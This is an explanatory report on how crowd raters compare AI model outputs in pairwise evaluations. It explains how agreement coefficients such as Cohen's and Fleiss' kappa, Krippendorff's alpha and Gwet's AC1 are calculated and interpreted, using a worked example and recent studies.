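# Inter-Rater Reliability in Crowdsourced Pairwise Evaluation of AI Outputs, and Its Effect on Win Rates

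## How crowd raters compare AI outputs

In pairwise evaluation, people compare two AI models by reading each model's response to the same prompt and choosing the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins against the other model. The method is common for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because many requests (a summary, a cover letter, advice on a lease) have no answer key that a computer could use to grade the response. Developers compare image and video generators in the same way.

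Some evaluations use expert raters, but large ones mostly rely on crowd raters, who are either workers paid for small tasks on an online platform or unpaid visitors who vote on a public website. Crowd raters are cheap and plentiful, but the evaluator knows little about them, and two of them comparing the same pair of responses often disagree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which raters agree about the same material, and so it indicates how closely other raters from the same pool would reproduce a result. The win rate alone doesn't show this, because it can be 60% whether the raters agreed about nearly every comparison or split over most of them.

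An evaluator could instead ask raters to score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, but one rater's 4 is another's 3, and a single rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. Raters don't need a shared scale to choose between two responses side by side. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) cite several earlier studies in which pairwise votes reliably detected small differences in text quality and separate scores did not.

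### From prompt to win rate

The prompts sampled for an evaluation limit what its win rate can measure. A model that writes good code can still lose on requests for poems. Gienapp and colleagues studied whether crowd workers can judge answers composed from search results, as AI search engines now give. They took 65 topics from a set of 301 compiled by the organisers of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations.

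Each model then responds to the same prompt, ideally with the same instructions and source material, so that differences between the responses reflect differences between the models. In this study, every topic had six responses, three from hired writers and three from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the same instructions and passages as the writers. Pairing each response with every other gives 15 comparisons per topic, or 975 in all. Many of these compare a human response with a GPT-4o response, and some compare two human responses or two GPT-4o responses, but the rater's task is the same as when comparing two models.

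The evaluator then hides the models' names, because a rater who knows that an answer comes from a famous model may vote for the reputation and hardly read the text. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once visitors know the names do not count towards its official rankings.

Position also influences raters, so evaluators shuffle the responses between left and right. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation, a bias that hiding names evidently does not prevent. Arena corrected for both biases in its statistics. Shuffling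 is a cruder remedy. If a rater always picks the left-hand response without reading, shuffling gives each model about half of that rater's votes, which favours neither model but still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Gienapp and colleagues went further and showed about a third of their pairs in both orders, which brought the number of comparisons to 1,352.

Raters' votes depend a good deal on what the evaluator asks. Gienapp and colleagues asked raters seven questions about each pair of responses. Six were about particular qualities, such as which response is easier to follow or covers more aspects of the topic, and allowed a neutral answer. The seventh was which response is better overall, and raters had to choose one. Two raters who see no difference will therefore disagree about half the time, even though they have the same opinion.

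Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave crowd raters six summaries of the same material, one written by a human and five by different models. The summaries were shown blind and in random order, and raters ranked them by overall quality. A ranking of six contains 15 pairwise results, so one careful reading replaces many separate votes.

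When several raters judge the same comparison, the evaluator needs an aggregation rule to combine their votes into one result, the obvious one being a simple majority. Gienapp and colleagues used a majority vote that gave more weight to workers with higher competence estimates from a statistical model, while Liu and colleagues averaged over the raters. Different rules can produce different win rates from the same votes.

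Evaluations report the results of pairwise comparisons to readers as win rates. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human-written summaries had win rates between 0.66 and 0.90 against the five models. A win rate of 0.66 means the human summary ranked above the model's about two times in three.

### Panels and open arenas

Both studies use a panel design, in which several raters judge the same comparison. Liu and colleagues had three raters for each sample. Gienapp and colleagues grouped their comparisons into questionnaires of 15 and gave each questionnaire to five workers from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid studies. The 420 workers cast five votes per question on each of 1,352 comparisons, which makes 6,760 votes per question and 47,320 across the seven questions.

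Five people answered the same question about the same two texts, so one can count how often they agreed and calculate a coefficient of agreement. With one vote per comparison, however, the same 6,760 votes could have covered five times as many comparisons. A questionnaire took about 25 minutes and paid $5.50, so a panel of five cost roughly $1.83 per comparison before the platform's fees, five times the cost of asking one person.

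The best-known open arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types their own prompt and gets responses from two anonymous models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions. Once the visitor votes, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next response.

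On Arena, usually only one visitor votes on a given comparison. In June 2025 Arena estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were new. Even when two visitors type the same prompt, they will probably get different models, and a model that comes up twice may word its answer differently the second time. So if one visitor prefers model X to model Y and another prefers Y to X, nobody can tell from the votes whether the two people judge differently or saw different material. Agreement between raters cannot be computed from these votes. Measuring it would require showing a sample of the old comparisons to new raters, which amounts to running a separate panel study.

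An open arena gets prompts that people actually wanted answered, and a very large number of votes. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, counted more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. Most conversations evidently end without a vote, partly because some of the site's modes don't prompt users to vote. By October the company was reporting tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article about Arena's funding round on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

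Arena has so many models that a list of win rates for every pair would be long and hard to read. It therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one score. The gap between two models' scores determines the probability that one beats the other, and the method chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Arena then ranks the models by score.

The rating gaps between top models are small. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking with 1,527 points. Two other Gemini 4 models followed with 1,520 and 1,513, and the models in seventh to tenth place scored between 1,503 and 1,501. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the 26 points between first and tenth place correspond to an expected win rate of about 54%, and the two points between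 seventh and tenth to about 50.3%. Arena rightly treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, but that margin covers only random variation in which votes were collected. A slight bias that many voters share, such as a preference for longer answers, does not shrink as votes accumulate and could easily be larger than these gaps.

### Reliability and validity

This kind of shared bias is also why reliability should be distinguished from validity. Reliability is how closely other raters from the same pool would reproduce the result, while validity is how well the result measures what the evaluator wants to measure.

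Suppose the prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One model says about four days, in a two-line answer. The other writes four well-organised paragraphs on containers, cooling and reheating, but says two weeks, which is dangerously wrong. Three raters skim both answers and all vote for the second because it seems more thorough. Three more raters from the same pool would quite likely do the same. The result is reliable, but it is wrong if the evaluation is supposed to find the more accurate model. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

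Whether the vote is invalid depends on the claim it is used to support, though. The three votes are a fine measure of which answer people like better at first reading. Much of the argument about crowd evaluation arises because people move from "people preferred this model" to "this model is better" without saying so. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skills that may help a model in Arena's web application contest as including whatever makes an application both appealing and functional. A visitor who clicks around for a minute can judge the appeal and some of the function, but is unlikely to find a security hole in the code.

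Gienapp and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who give a single overall judgment of a response tend to give too little weight to its factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, in studies where model-written summaries beat human ones, an overall preference mixes up how smoothly a text reads with how much it contains. In their own study, raters also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25. A rater who went by smoothness alone would have favoured those two models, but the overall rankings favoured the human summaries, so the smoother text does not always win. Having to think about faithfulness may have influenced these raters, and an ordinary "which is better?"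 question does not require it.

A panel does not help when most workers cannot do the task, as Gienapp and colleagues make clear in explaining why they used five workers per comparison. They distributed the pairs at random, so most of the workers on any one pair are unlikely to misunderstand the task or do it badly at the same time, and the majority can outvote an occasional careless worker. This reasoning assumes that workers fail independently, which is not the case if most of them cannot do the task. The researchers therefore compared a sample of the crowd's results with expert judgments and found no sign of such a general failure.

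That check is reassuring for the questions they asked, but they left out factual correctness because judging it would have meant comparing each response closely with its sources. Leaving it out seems sensible when workers spend under two minutes on a pair, though it means that even a well-run panel with an expert check can fail to address the rice problem.

### Ten comparisons of models X and Y

The calculations in the rest of this report use a small set of invented votes. Three raters, A, B and C, each judge the same ten comparisons of two models, X and Y. The raters don't see the models' names, the sides are random, and ties are not allowed. X wins seven comparisons, four unanimously and three by two votes to one. Y wins the other three, one unanimously and two by two votes to one.

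| Comparison | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Votes for X | Votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | X | X | X | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | X | X | X | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | X | X | X | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | X | X | Y | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | X | X | Y | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | X | Y | X | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | X | Y | Y | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Y | Y | X | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Y | Y | Y | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 20 | 10 |

Of the 30 votes, 20 go to X and 10 to Y.

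## Measuring agreement: percent agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of pairs of votes on the same comparison that match. Raters A, B and C form three pairs, so the ten comparisons in the table above contain 30 pairs of votes. All three pairs match on each of the five unanimous comparisons, and one pair matches on each of the five two-to-one splits. That makes 15 + 5 = 20 matches out of 30, or 0.667.

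Some papers use the same name for a different measure. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to check automatic graders against human ones, defines percentage agreement as the share of votes that match the majority. By that definition, the ten comparisons score 25 out of 30, or 0.833. The share of comparisons with unanimous votes would be 0.5. Readers comparing "83% agreement" in one evaluation with "67%" in another should check that both use the same definition.

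Percent agreement also counts matches that happen by chance. Two people who toss coins will agree on about half of the comparisons. If they can also vote for a tie, and choose among the three answers at random, they will agree on about a third. Raters also match by chance more often when one answer is much more common than the rest. Artstein and Poesio (2008) give these two effects as reasons why percentages from different studies are hard to compare, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures for text labeling.

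### Four ways to correct for chance

Statisticians therefore rescale the figure so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of these chance-corrected coefficients share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In each coefficient, the numerator is the agreement raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. The coefficient is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance. Nobody can observe chance agreement directly, so each coefficient relies on an assumption about how raters would vote if the responses had no influence on their votes.

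The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960). It applies to two fixed raters who judge the same material. Chance agreement is calculated as if each rater voted at random at their own overall rate. If rater A picks X in 80% of comparisons and rater B in 60%, by chance both would pick X in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of comparisons and both would pick Y in 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so chance agreement is 0.56. If they actually agree on 80% of comparisons, kappa is (0.8 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

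Raters A and C agree on only six comparisons, as do B and C, but kappa is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second. B and C both pick X less often than A does, which lowers their chance agreement to 0.52, so more of their observed agreement of 0.6 is above chance.

Crowd evaluations seldom have two fixed raters. In the study by Gienapp and colleagues, for instance, the panel changed from one questionnaire to the next. Joseph Fleiss proposed a coefficient for this situation in 1971. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes on every comparison but doesn't need to know who cast them. It assumes that all raters would draw their votes at random from one common pot, filled with the votes that the whole panel actually cast. In the ten comparisons, 20 votes out of 30 went to X and ten to Y:

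chance agreement = (20/30)² + (10/30)² = 0.556

Fleiss' kappa = (0.667 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.25

The name "Fleiss's kappa" is misleading. Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss extended Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955 that also pools the votes, but later papers often present the result as Cohen's kappa for several raters.

Pooling matters when raters lean different ways. Artstein and Poesio imagine a client who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who mostly recommends buying and a pessimist who mostly recommends selling. Cohen's formula sets a lower expected agreement for such a pair, which partly offsets their disagreements in the score. That is reasonable if the client wants to know how far to trust the advice they agree on. But someone who wants to know whether two other analysts would give the same advice shouldn't make this allowance, because a difference in temperament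 hinders reproducing the result as much as a careless error does. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pooled coefficients for measuring reliability. Pooling clearly suits crowd evaluation because the evaluator regards the raters as interchangeable. In practice the choice rarely changes the coefficient much. For A and B, the pooled version gives 0.52 instead of 0.55.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the votes but starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

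alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of votes that don't match, here 10 out of 30, or 0.333. Expected disagreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from all 30, without replacement, differ. The first is X and the second Y with probability (20/30) × (10/29), and the reverse order is equally likely, so expected disagreement is 400/870, or 0.460. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.460 = 0.275.

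Alpha (0.275) is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa (0.25) because the two formulas calculate chance agreement differently. Alpha in effect draws one vote, then draws a second from the remaining 29. Fleiss' formula draws the second from all 30, so a vote can match itself, which slightly overstates chance agreement. With a few hundred comparisons, the difference is negligible. Otherwise the two coefficients define chance agreement in the same way, and alpha's advantage is that it can handle missing votes and ordered answers.

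Gwet's AC1 rests on a different idea. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed it as a more stable alternative to kappa, which can give surprisingly low values when raters nearly always agree. AC1 assumes that raters decide some cases with confidence and guess on the rest, and that only the matches produced by guessing are due to chance. To estimate how much guessing went on, Gwet uses the vote totals: the closer they are to an even split, the more guessing the formula assumes. If p is the share of votes for X, the estimated probability of a guess is 4p(1 − p), and a guess matches the other vote half the time, so

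chance agreement = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.444

AC1 = (0.667 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444) = 0.40

For the same 30 votes, with an observed agreement of 0.667, Fleiss' kappa is 0.25, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.275 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.40. Most of the difference comes from X's lead in the vote totals. If the totals were 15 and 15, chance agreement would be 0.5 for both Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1. As the totals become lopsided, Fleiss' figure rises because two votes drawn at random are more likely to match. Gwet's falls by the same amount because lopsided totals imply less guessing in that model. With two thirds of the votes for X, chance agreement is 0.556 for Fleiss and 0.444 for Gwet.

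One could also fix chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of the totals, assuming that a random voter would choose each answer equally often. This coefficient, known as S or Randolph's kappa, is 0.33 here. An old objection to S is that it rises when the evaluator adds an answer nobody uses. If the evaluator adds a tie button that no rater presses and counts it as a third category, S rises from 0.33 to 0.50 even though the votes are the same. AC1 has the same weakness and rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Fleiss' kappa and alpha do not change.

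### Recording votes by model or by position

The table labels the votes X and Y, but the raters saw only a left and a right response, so an evaluator could also record the votes as "left" and "right". Suppose the shuffle gave all three raters the same order, with X on the left in comparisons 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9 and on the right in the others. There are then 15 votes for the left response and 15 for the right.

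Percent agreement stays at 0.667 because two raters who chose the same response still match. But the totals are now even, at 15 each, so chance agreement is 0.5 under both Fleiss' and Gwet's assumptions, and expected disagreement for alpha is 2 × 15 × 15 / 870 = 0.517.

| Coefficient | Votes recorded as X or Y | Votes recorded as left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.667 | 0.667 |
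| Fleiss' kappa | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.275 | 0.36 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

When answers are recorded by position and the shuffle balances the totals, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 coincide, which largely removes the disagreement about how to correct for chance. Artstein and Poesio give the general rule that Scott's pi, and therefore Fleiss' kappa, equals S when the answers are evenly split and is lower otherwise. Recording answers this way can therefore raise kappa or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

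When judgments are recorded as left or right, the coefficient measures whether raters pick the same response from a pair more often than they would by tossing coins. When judgments are recorded as X or Y, it measures whether raters agree on which comparisons X won and which Y won, beyond the agreement expected from X being more popular overall. The first measure seems more relevant to a win rate. The second matters more to a developer who wants to know which prompts Y handles better, because that depends on whether Y's few wins would recur with new raters.

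When one model wins nearly every vote, alpha can depend heavily on whether votes are recorded by model or by position. Suppose X wins all 30 votes. Recorded by model, observed and expected disagreement are both 0, so alpha is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. Recorded by position, with X on each side five times, expected disagreement is again 0.517 and alpha is exactly 1. If one rater switches to Y in one comparison, alpha by model becomes exactly 0, although 28 of the 30 pairs still match. Alpha by position is about 0.87. The model-based 0 reflects the fact that no other rater supported the one vote for Y, and it would be absurd to conclude from it that these raters are unreliable judges of which response is better.

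If each rater gets a separate shuffle, "left" no longer refers to the same response for everyone, so recording votes by position requires a common label, such as a "first" and "second" response assigned at random. The result also depends slightly on the random placement. If the majority's choice had been on the left in all ten comparisons, 25 of the 30 votes would have been "left" and Fleiss' kappa would have been −0.20. The probability of that is 1 in 1,024 here, and in a large evaluation the left and right totals will be close to even. Because random placement makes chance agreement 0.5 by design, the evaluator can use 0.5 instead of calculating it from the totals.

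Position can also have the opposite effect and inflate agreement. Suppose three raters always click on the left without reading the outputs, and all three see the same balanced arrangement. Recording by model gives 15 votes for each model and an alpha of 1. Recording by position makes alpha undefined, which at least alerts the evaluator that something is wrong. The left and right totals are worth checking whichever way one records the votes.

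### The prevalence problem

Coefficients that pool the votes tend to give low values when one answer is much more common than the other. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

Two raters who each pick X 90% of the time, independently of each other, both pick X in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comparisons and both pick Y in 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is 0. AC1 for the same raters is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. An evaluation could correctly report either figure for the same votes.

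*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), a study of search systems, provides a real example of this. The researchers paid 46 annotators to grade retrieved documents, with at least three annotators per document. One question, labelled Complete, asked whether the document fully resolved the searcher's need with nothing important left to add. Annotators said yes in 11.8% of their yes-or-no answers. Fleiss' kappa on these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

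Either coefficient implies a percent agreement of about 88%. When one annotator marked a document incomplete, another agreed about 93% of the time, but when one marked a document complete, another agreed only about 48% of the time. That 48% is far above the 12% expected by chance, but still too low to identify complete documents reliably. The AC1 of 0.846 reflects the high agreement on the many incomplete documents, while the kappa of 0.411 mostly reflects the weaker agreement on the few complete ones.

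Schmidt and colleagues also worked out which of two search systems each annotator's grades favoured. Pairs of annotators agreed on the favoured system 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.421. So 72% agreement on a fairly balanced choice produced almost the same kappa as 88% agreement on a lopsided question.

The gap between percent agreement and alpha can be even wider. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked professional raters on a crowdsourcing platform whether chatbot messages showed any of 13 human-like behaviours. Three raters judged each message. They agreed 95.57% of the time on explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI, but alpha was only 0.101. Agreement on empathy was much lower, at 55.57%, yet alpha was about the same, at 0.111.

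Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were usually absent and that alpha can be low in such data even when raw agreement is high. This explains the relationship-reference result well, since its alpha and percent agreement together imply that raters marked the behaviour in only about 2.5% of their answers, and that when one rater did so, another agreed perhaps one time in eight. It can't explain the empathy result. An alpha of 0.111 with 55.57% agreement implies that the votes were split almost evenly, so the raters didn't agree about what counts as empathy. Percent agreement distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to report it next to any corrected coefficient.

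### The dispute over chance

Defenders of kappa and alpha don't consider these low values a defect. Artstein and Poesio argue that raters are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart. When 95% of cases belong to one category, raters who give almost every case that label will agree on about 90% of cases and usually be right, without having distinguished anything. Their labels for the rare category are a better test of whether they can. Artstein and Poesio show that on very lopsided data, kappa is close to the probability that when one rater gives the rare answer, the other does too. Someone who sees a low kappa next to a high percent agreement can interpret the kappa as roughly that probability.

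The other side objects to how the calculation defines chance. Xie (2013), who prefers AC1 to Cohen's kappa, describes chance agreement as what happens when at least one rater guesses or rates at random. By that standard, an 82% chance rate looks odd, because it assumes that both raters might have voted at random on every comparison and happened to guess at a 90:10 ratio. If X really is better nine times out of ten, careful raters will vote for it nine times out of ten, and the pooled formula will then attribute to chance much of the agreement that came from their good judgment.

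AC1 also relies on a doubtful assumption, that vote totals show how much raters guessed. Votes may split evenly because raters clicked at random, or because they judged every comparison carefully and the two models are equally good. A lopsided split may mean that the raters were sure or that they all pressed the same button. Two people who independently say no to 90% of questions without reading them get the AC1 of 0.78 calculated above. Vach and Gerke (2023) argue that AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa, and the formula for two answers supports this. AC1 subtracts 2p(1 − p), which is the rate at which independent raters would disagree. Kappa subtracts the rate at which they would agree, so a reader used to kappa will misread AC1.

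Supporters of AC1 could reply that nobody votes like that in a real evaluation. This is a strong reply for blind pairwise votes, because a rater who doesn't know which response came from X can't choose X 90% of the time without judging the responses. Suppose X's response is better in every comparison, and each rater independently recognizes this 90% of the time and votes for Y by random error the other 10%. Two such raters agree on 82% of comparisons, but kappa calculated by model is 0, even though both are excellent raters. The kappa of 0 is correct only in that their votes for Y are errors and don't identify real wins for Y. If the votes are instead recorded by position, and X appears equally often in each position, kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64, which describes how well they judge much more fairly.

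For win rates, the dispute is less serious than the literature suggests. If the evaluator records votes by position or by a random label, it hardly matters which side is right. But "yes" and "no" can't be shuffled this way when the question is about a single response, such as whether it contains a factual error. For those questions, the pooled coefficients seem safer if the rare answer is the one that matters, as it usually is with errors, because AC1 alone would hide weak agreement on that answer. Reporting several coefficients takes little effort, since the free software in Gwet (2019), *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, calculates all of them.

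### Ties and graded preferences

A tie option lets two raters who see no difference between the responses agree, whereas a forced choice would often make them pick different ones. It also creates a new kind of disagreement, because one rater may mark a tie despite slightly preferring the response that another rater votes for. The evaluator has to decide how serious that disagreement is.

The simplest measures, called nominal, treat a vote for the first model, a vote for the second and a tie as three unrelated categories. Elangovan and colleagues class pairwise preferences as nominal data, and when raters must choose one of two responses, any other treatment gives the same result. The treatment matters when ties are allowed, because a vote for the first model is surely closer to a tie than to a vote for the second.

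Suppose raters A, B and C could also vote for a tie, and the outvoted rater in each of comparisons 5 to 9 had done so. X would have 18 votes, Y seven and the tie five. If the votes are treated as nominal, the same 20 of 30 pairs match, so percent agreement is still 0.667. Nominal alpha rises from 0.275 to 0.42 because matches by chance are less likely with three answers.

Alpha can also take distance into account. Instead of counting each mismatch as 1, Krippendorff weights it by the squared difference between the two answers, in both the observed and the expected disagreement. If X is 1, a tie 0 and Y −1, a clash between X and a tie counts 1 and a clash between X and Y counts 4. This is interval alpha. All the mismatches in the example are now of the mild kind, while random pairs from the hat would often set X against Y:

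observed disagreement = 10 × 1 / 30 = 0.333

expected disagreement = 2 × (18 × 5 × 1 + 7 × 5 × 1 + 18 × 7 × 4) / 870 = 1.446

interval alpha = 1 − 0.333 / 1.446 = 0.77

Ordinal alpha is similar but uses only the order of the answers. It measures the distance between two answers by how many of the votes lie between them on the scale, so the evaluator needn't assume that the steps are equal. Here it is 0.74. The 30 votes, with percent agreement unchanged, therefore yield 0.42, 0.74 or 0.77, depending on how one defines the distance between a win and a tie.

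That distance depends on what raters mean by a tie. If they mean that the responses are about equally good, the middle position makes sense. If some choose a tie because they couldn't follow either response, their votes don't measure preference, and it would be better to offer a separate "can't tell" button and treat votes for it as missing.

Many evaluations use a five-point scale: X much better, X slightly better, about the same, Y slightly better, Y much better. A nominal coefficient suits these votes badly because it treats a disagreement between "X much better" and "X slightly better" as equal to one between "X much better" and "Y much better". In a worked example by Krippendorff, four observers place 12 items in five ordered categories, and alpha is 0.743 in its nominal form, 0.815 in its ordinal form and 0.849 in its interval form. The ordinal and interval values are higher because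 most of the disagreements are between neighbouring categories.

For two fixed raters, weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. Cohen introduced it in *Weighted kappa* (1968). The evaluator sets a weight for each possible pair of answers, from 0 for a match to 1 for the worst disagreement, then compares the total observed weight with the total expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into three types and disagree on 12. Counting six of the 12 as half-disagreements reduces observed disagreement from 0.12 to 0.09 and raises kappa from 0.801 to 0.816.

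Choosing the weights is a matter of judgment, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different reasonable choices give different values of alpha for the same data, which makes any one value hard to interpret. On a five-point preference scale numbered from 2 to −2, interval alpha treats "X much better" against "about the same" as equal to "X slightly better" against "Y slightly better", because both pairs are two steps apart. But only in the second pair do the raters prefer different outputs. An evaluator who collects five-point votes but publishes a win rate should therefore also calculate agreement on the votes reduced to X, Y and tie, since the win rate is based on those.

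### Missing votes and margins of error

Crowd workers skip questions and drop out, so the number of votes often differs between comparisons. Standard Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes on every comparison. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary, which is why Elangovan and colleagues used it for MT-Bench, a public set of human votes on pairs of chatbot responses in which the number of raters varies by comparison.

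Krippendorff's alpha handles uneven panels by pairing the votes within each comparison and dividing each pair's count by the number of votes minus one. Four votes form 12 ordered pairs that each count one third, for a total of four, while two votes form two ordered pairs that each count as one, for a total of two. Each vote therefore carries the same weight, however many others it is paired with. Alpha excludes a lone vote because it has no partner, which removes practically every vote on an open arena. In the example with four observers, seven of the 48 possible votes are missing and one of the remaining 41 stands alone, so the calculation uses 40.

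Krippendorff's alpha doesn't correct for votes that are missing for a reason. If rater C had skipped comparison 5, where C was in the minority, alpha for the ten comparisons would rise from 0.275 to 0.38. If C had instead skipped comparison 1, where everyone agreed, alpha would fall to 0.26. People are more likely to skip comparisons they find difficult, and those are the ones they would have disagreed on, so alpha is probably too high when many votes are missing.

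Alpha is calculated from a sample, so it also needs a margin of error. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's view that the distribution of alpha is unknown and that evaluators must get confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data they already have. In the small example, an evaluator would draw ten comparisons at random from the ten in the table, allowing repeats and keeping each comparison's three votes together. A draw might include comparison 3 twice and comparison 8 not at all. The evaluator would calculate alpha for each of thousands of such draws. The range containing the middle 95% of these values is the confidence interval.

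The range for the ten comparisons is about −0.16 to 0.69, so ten comparisons are too few to show whether these raters agree well or hardly at all. Reporting alpha to three decimal places, as 0.275, overstates its precision. Schmidt and colleagues had 7,080 grades on 2,268 documents, and their alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, with a 95% interval from 0.535 to 0.604.

The draws should follow the structure of the data. Some comparisons in that study shared a search query, so Schmidt and colleagues treated each query as one block when they calculated their intervals. Gienapp and colleagues built 15 comparisons from each topic, so for their data one would draw whole topics. If a topic is confusing, raters may disagree on all 15 of its comparisons, and drawing those comparisons separately would make the interval too narrow. Even a correct interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty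 from the choice of comparisons, not from the choice of raters. If there are three raters and one is unusual, the true uncertainty about the wider pool of raters is larger than the interval shows.

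## What a high or low agreement value tells us

An alpha of 0.275 is poor by commonly used published thresholds, and many pairwise evaluations of AI outputs have values as low or lower. Whether this discredits their win rates depends on what the thresholds were meant for and how the evaluators combine the votes.

### Where the thresholds come from

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the rest. The convention comes from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories so that researchers can look for relationships between the categories. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff remarked that such relationships tended to be statistically insignificant when the sorting's reliability was below 0.80. Unreliable sorting can hide a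 real relationship from a statistical test, so this was useful advice for people planning such tests. Other uses may need a higher or lower minimum. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text on a University of York website, what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for.

The more lenient scale comes from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It calls a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for the paper's example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The two agreed on only 64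 of 149 Winnipeg patients. Reference pages such as the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* now list the divisions as benchmarks for kappa in general.

The two scales conflict. A value of 0.65 is substantial according to Landis and Koch but too low to use by Krippendorff's convention. The same votes can also fall into different bands depending on the coefficient. On the Landis and Koch scale, Schmidt and colleagues' kappa of 0.411 for complete documents is moderate, while the AC1 of 0.846 for the same answers is almost perfect.

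High values on either scale are hard to reach with pairwise votes. With two answers and random positions, chance agreement is 0.5, so an alpha of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs of votes match. This requires about 95% of the rater pool to prefer the same response in a typical comparison. Coders who apply a written definition of "sports report" can be expected to agree this often. But raters choosing the better of two competent cover letters have no such definition to learn, and it would be surprising if 95% of them preferred the same one.

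Researchers also use ratings differently in content analysis and panel evaluation. In content analysis, they often check agreement on a sample of texts and then have single coders classify the rest. Each of those classifications depends on one person, so agreement between individuals is the right thing to check. In a panel evaluation, the result combines several people's votes.

### Values from recent studies

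Recent pairwise studies have found agreement ranging from slight to almost perfect. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), three computer science undergraduates chose between research proposals written by four AI models. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people saw two captioned images and chose the caption that better matched its image. In another task, they chose the better of two captions for a single image.

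| Study | Raters | What each rater decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gienapp and colleagues | 420 crowd workers, five per comparison | Which of two answers is better overall; no ties | alpha 0.17 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | The same workers | Seven questions about the two answers, averaged | alpha 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three undergraduates | Which of two research proposals is the more suitable next experiment; ties allowed | alpha 0.238 |
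| Schmidt and colleagues | 46 paid graduates, three per comparison | Which of two search systems did better, worked out from each person's document grades | 72.1%; Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| Minni and colleagues | Eight participants | Which of two captions for one image is better | 90%; mean Cohen's kappa 0.78 |
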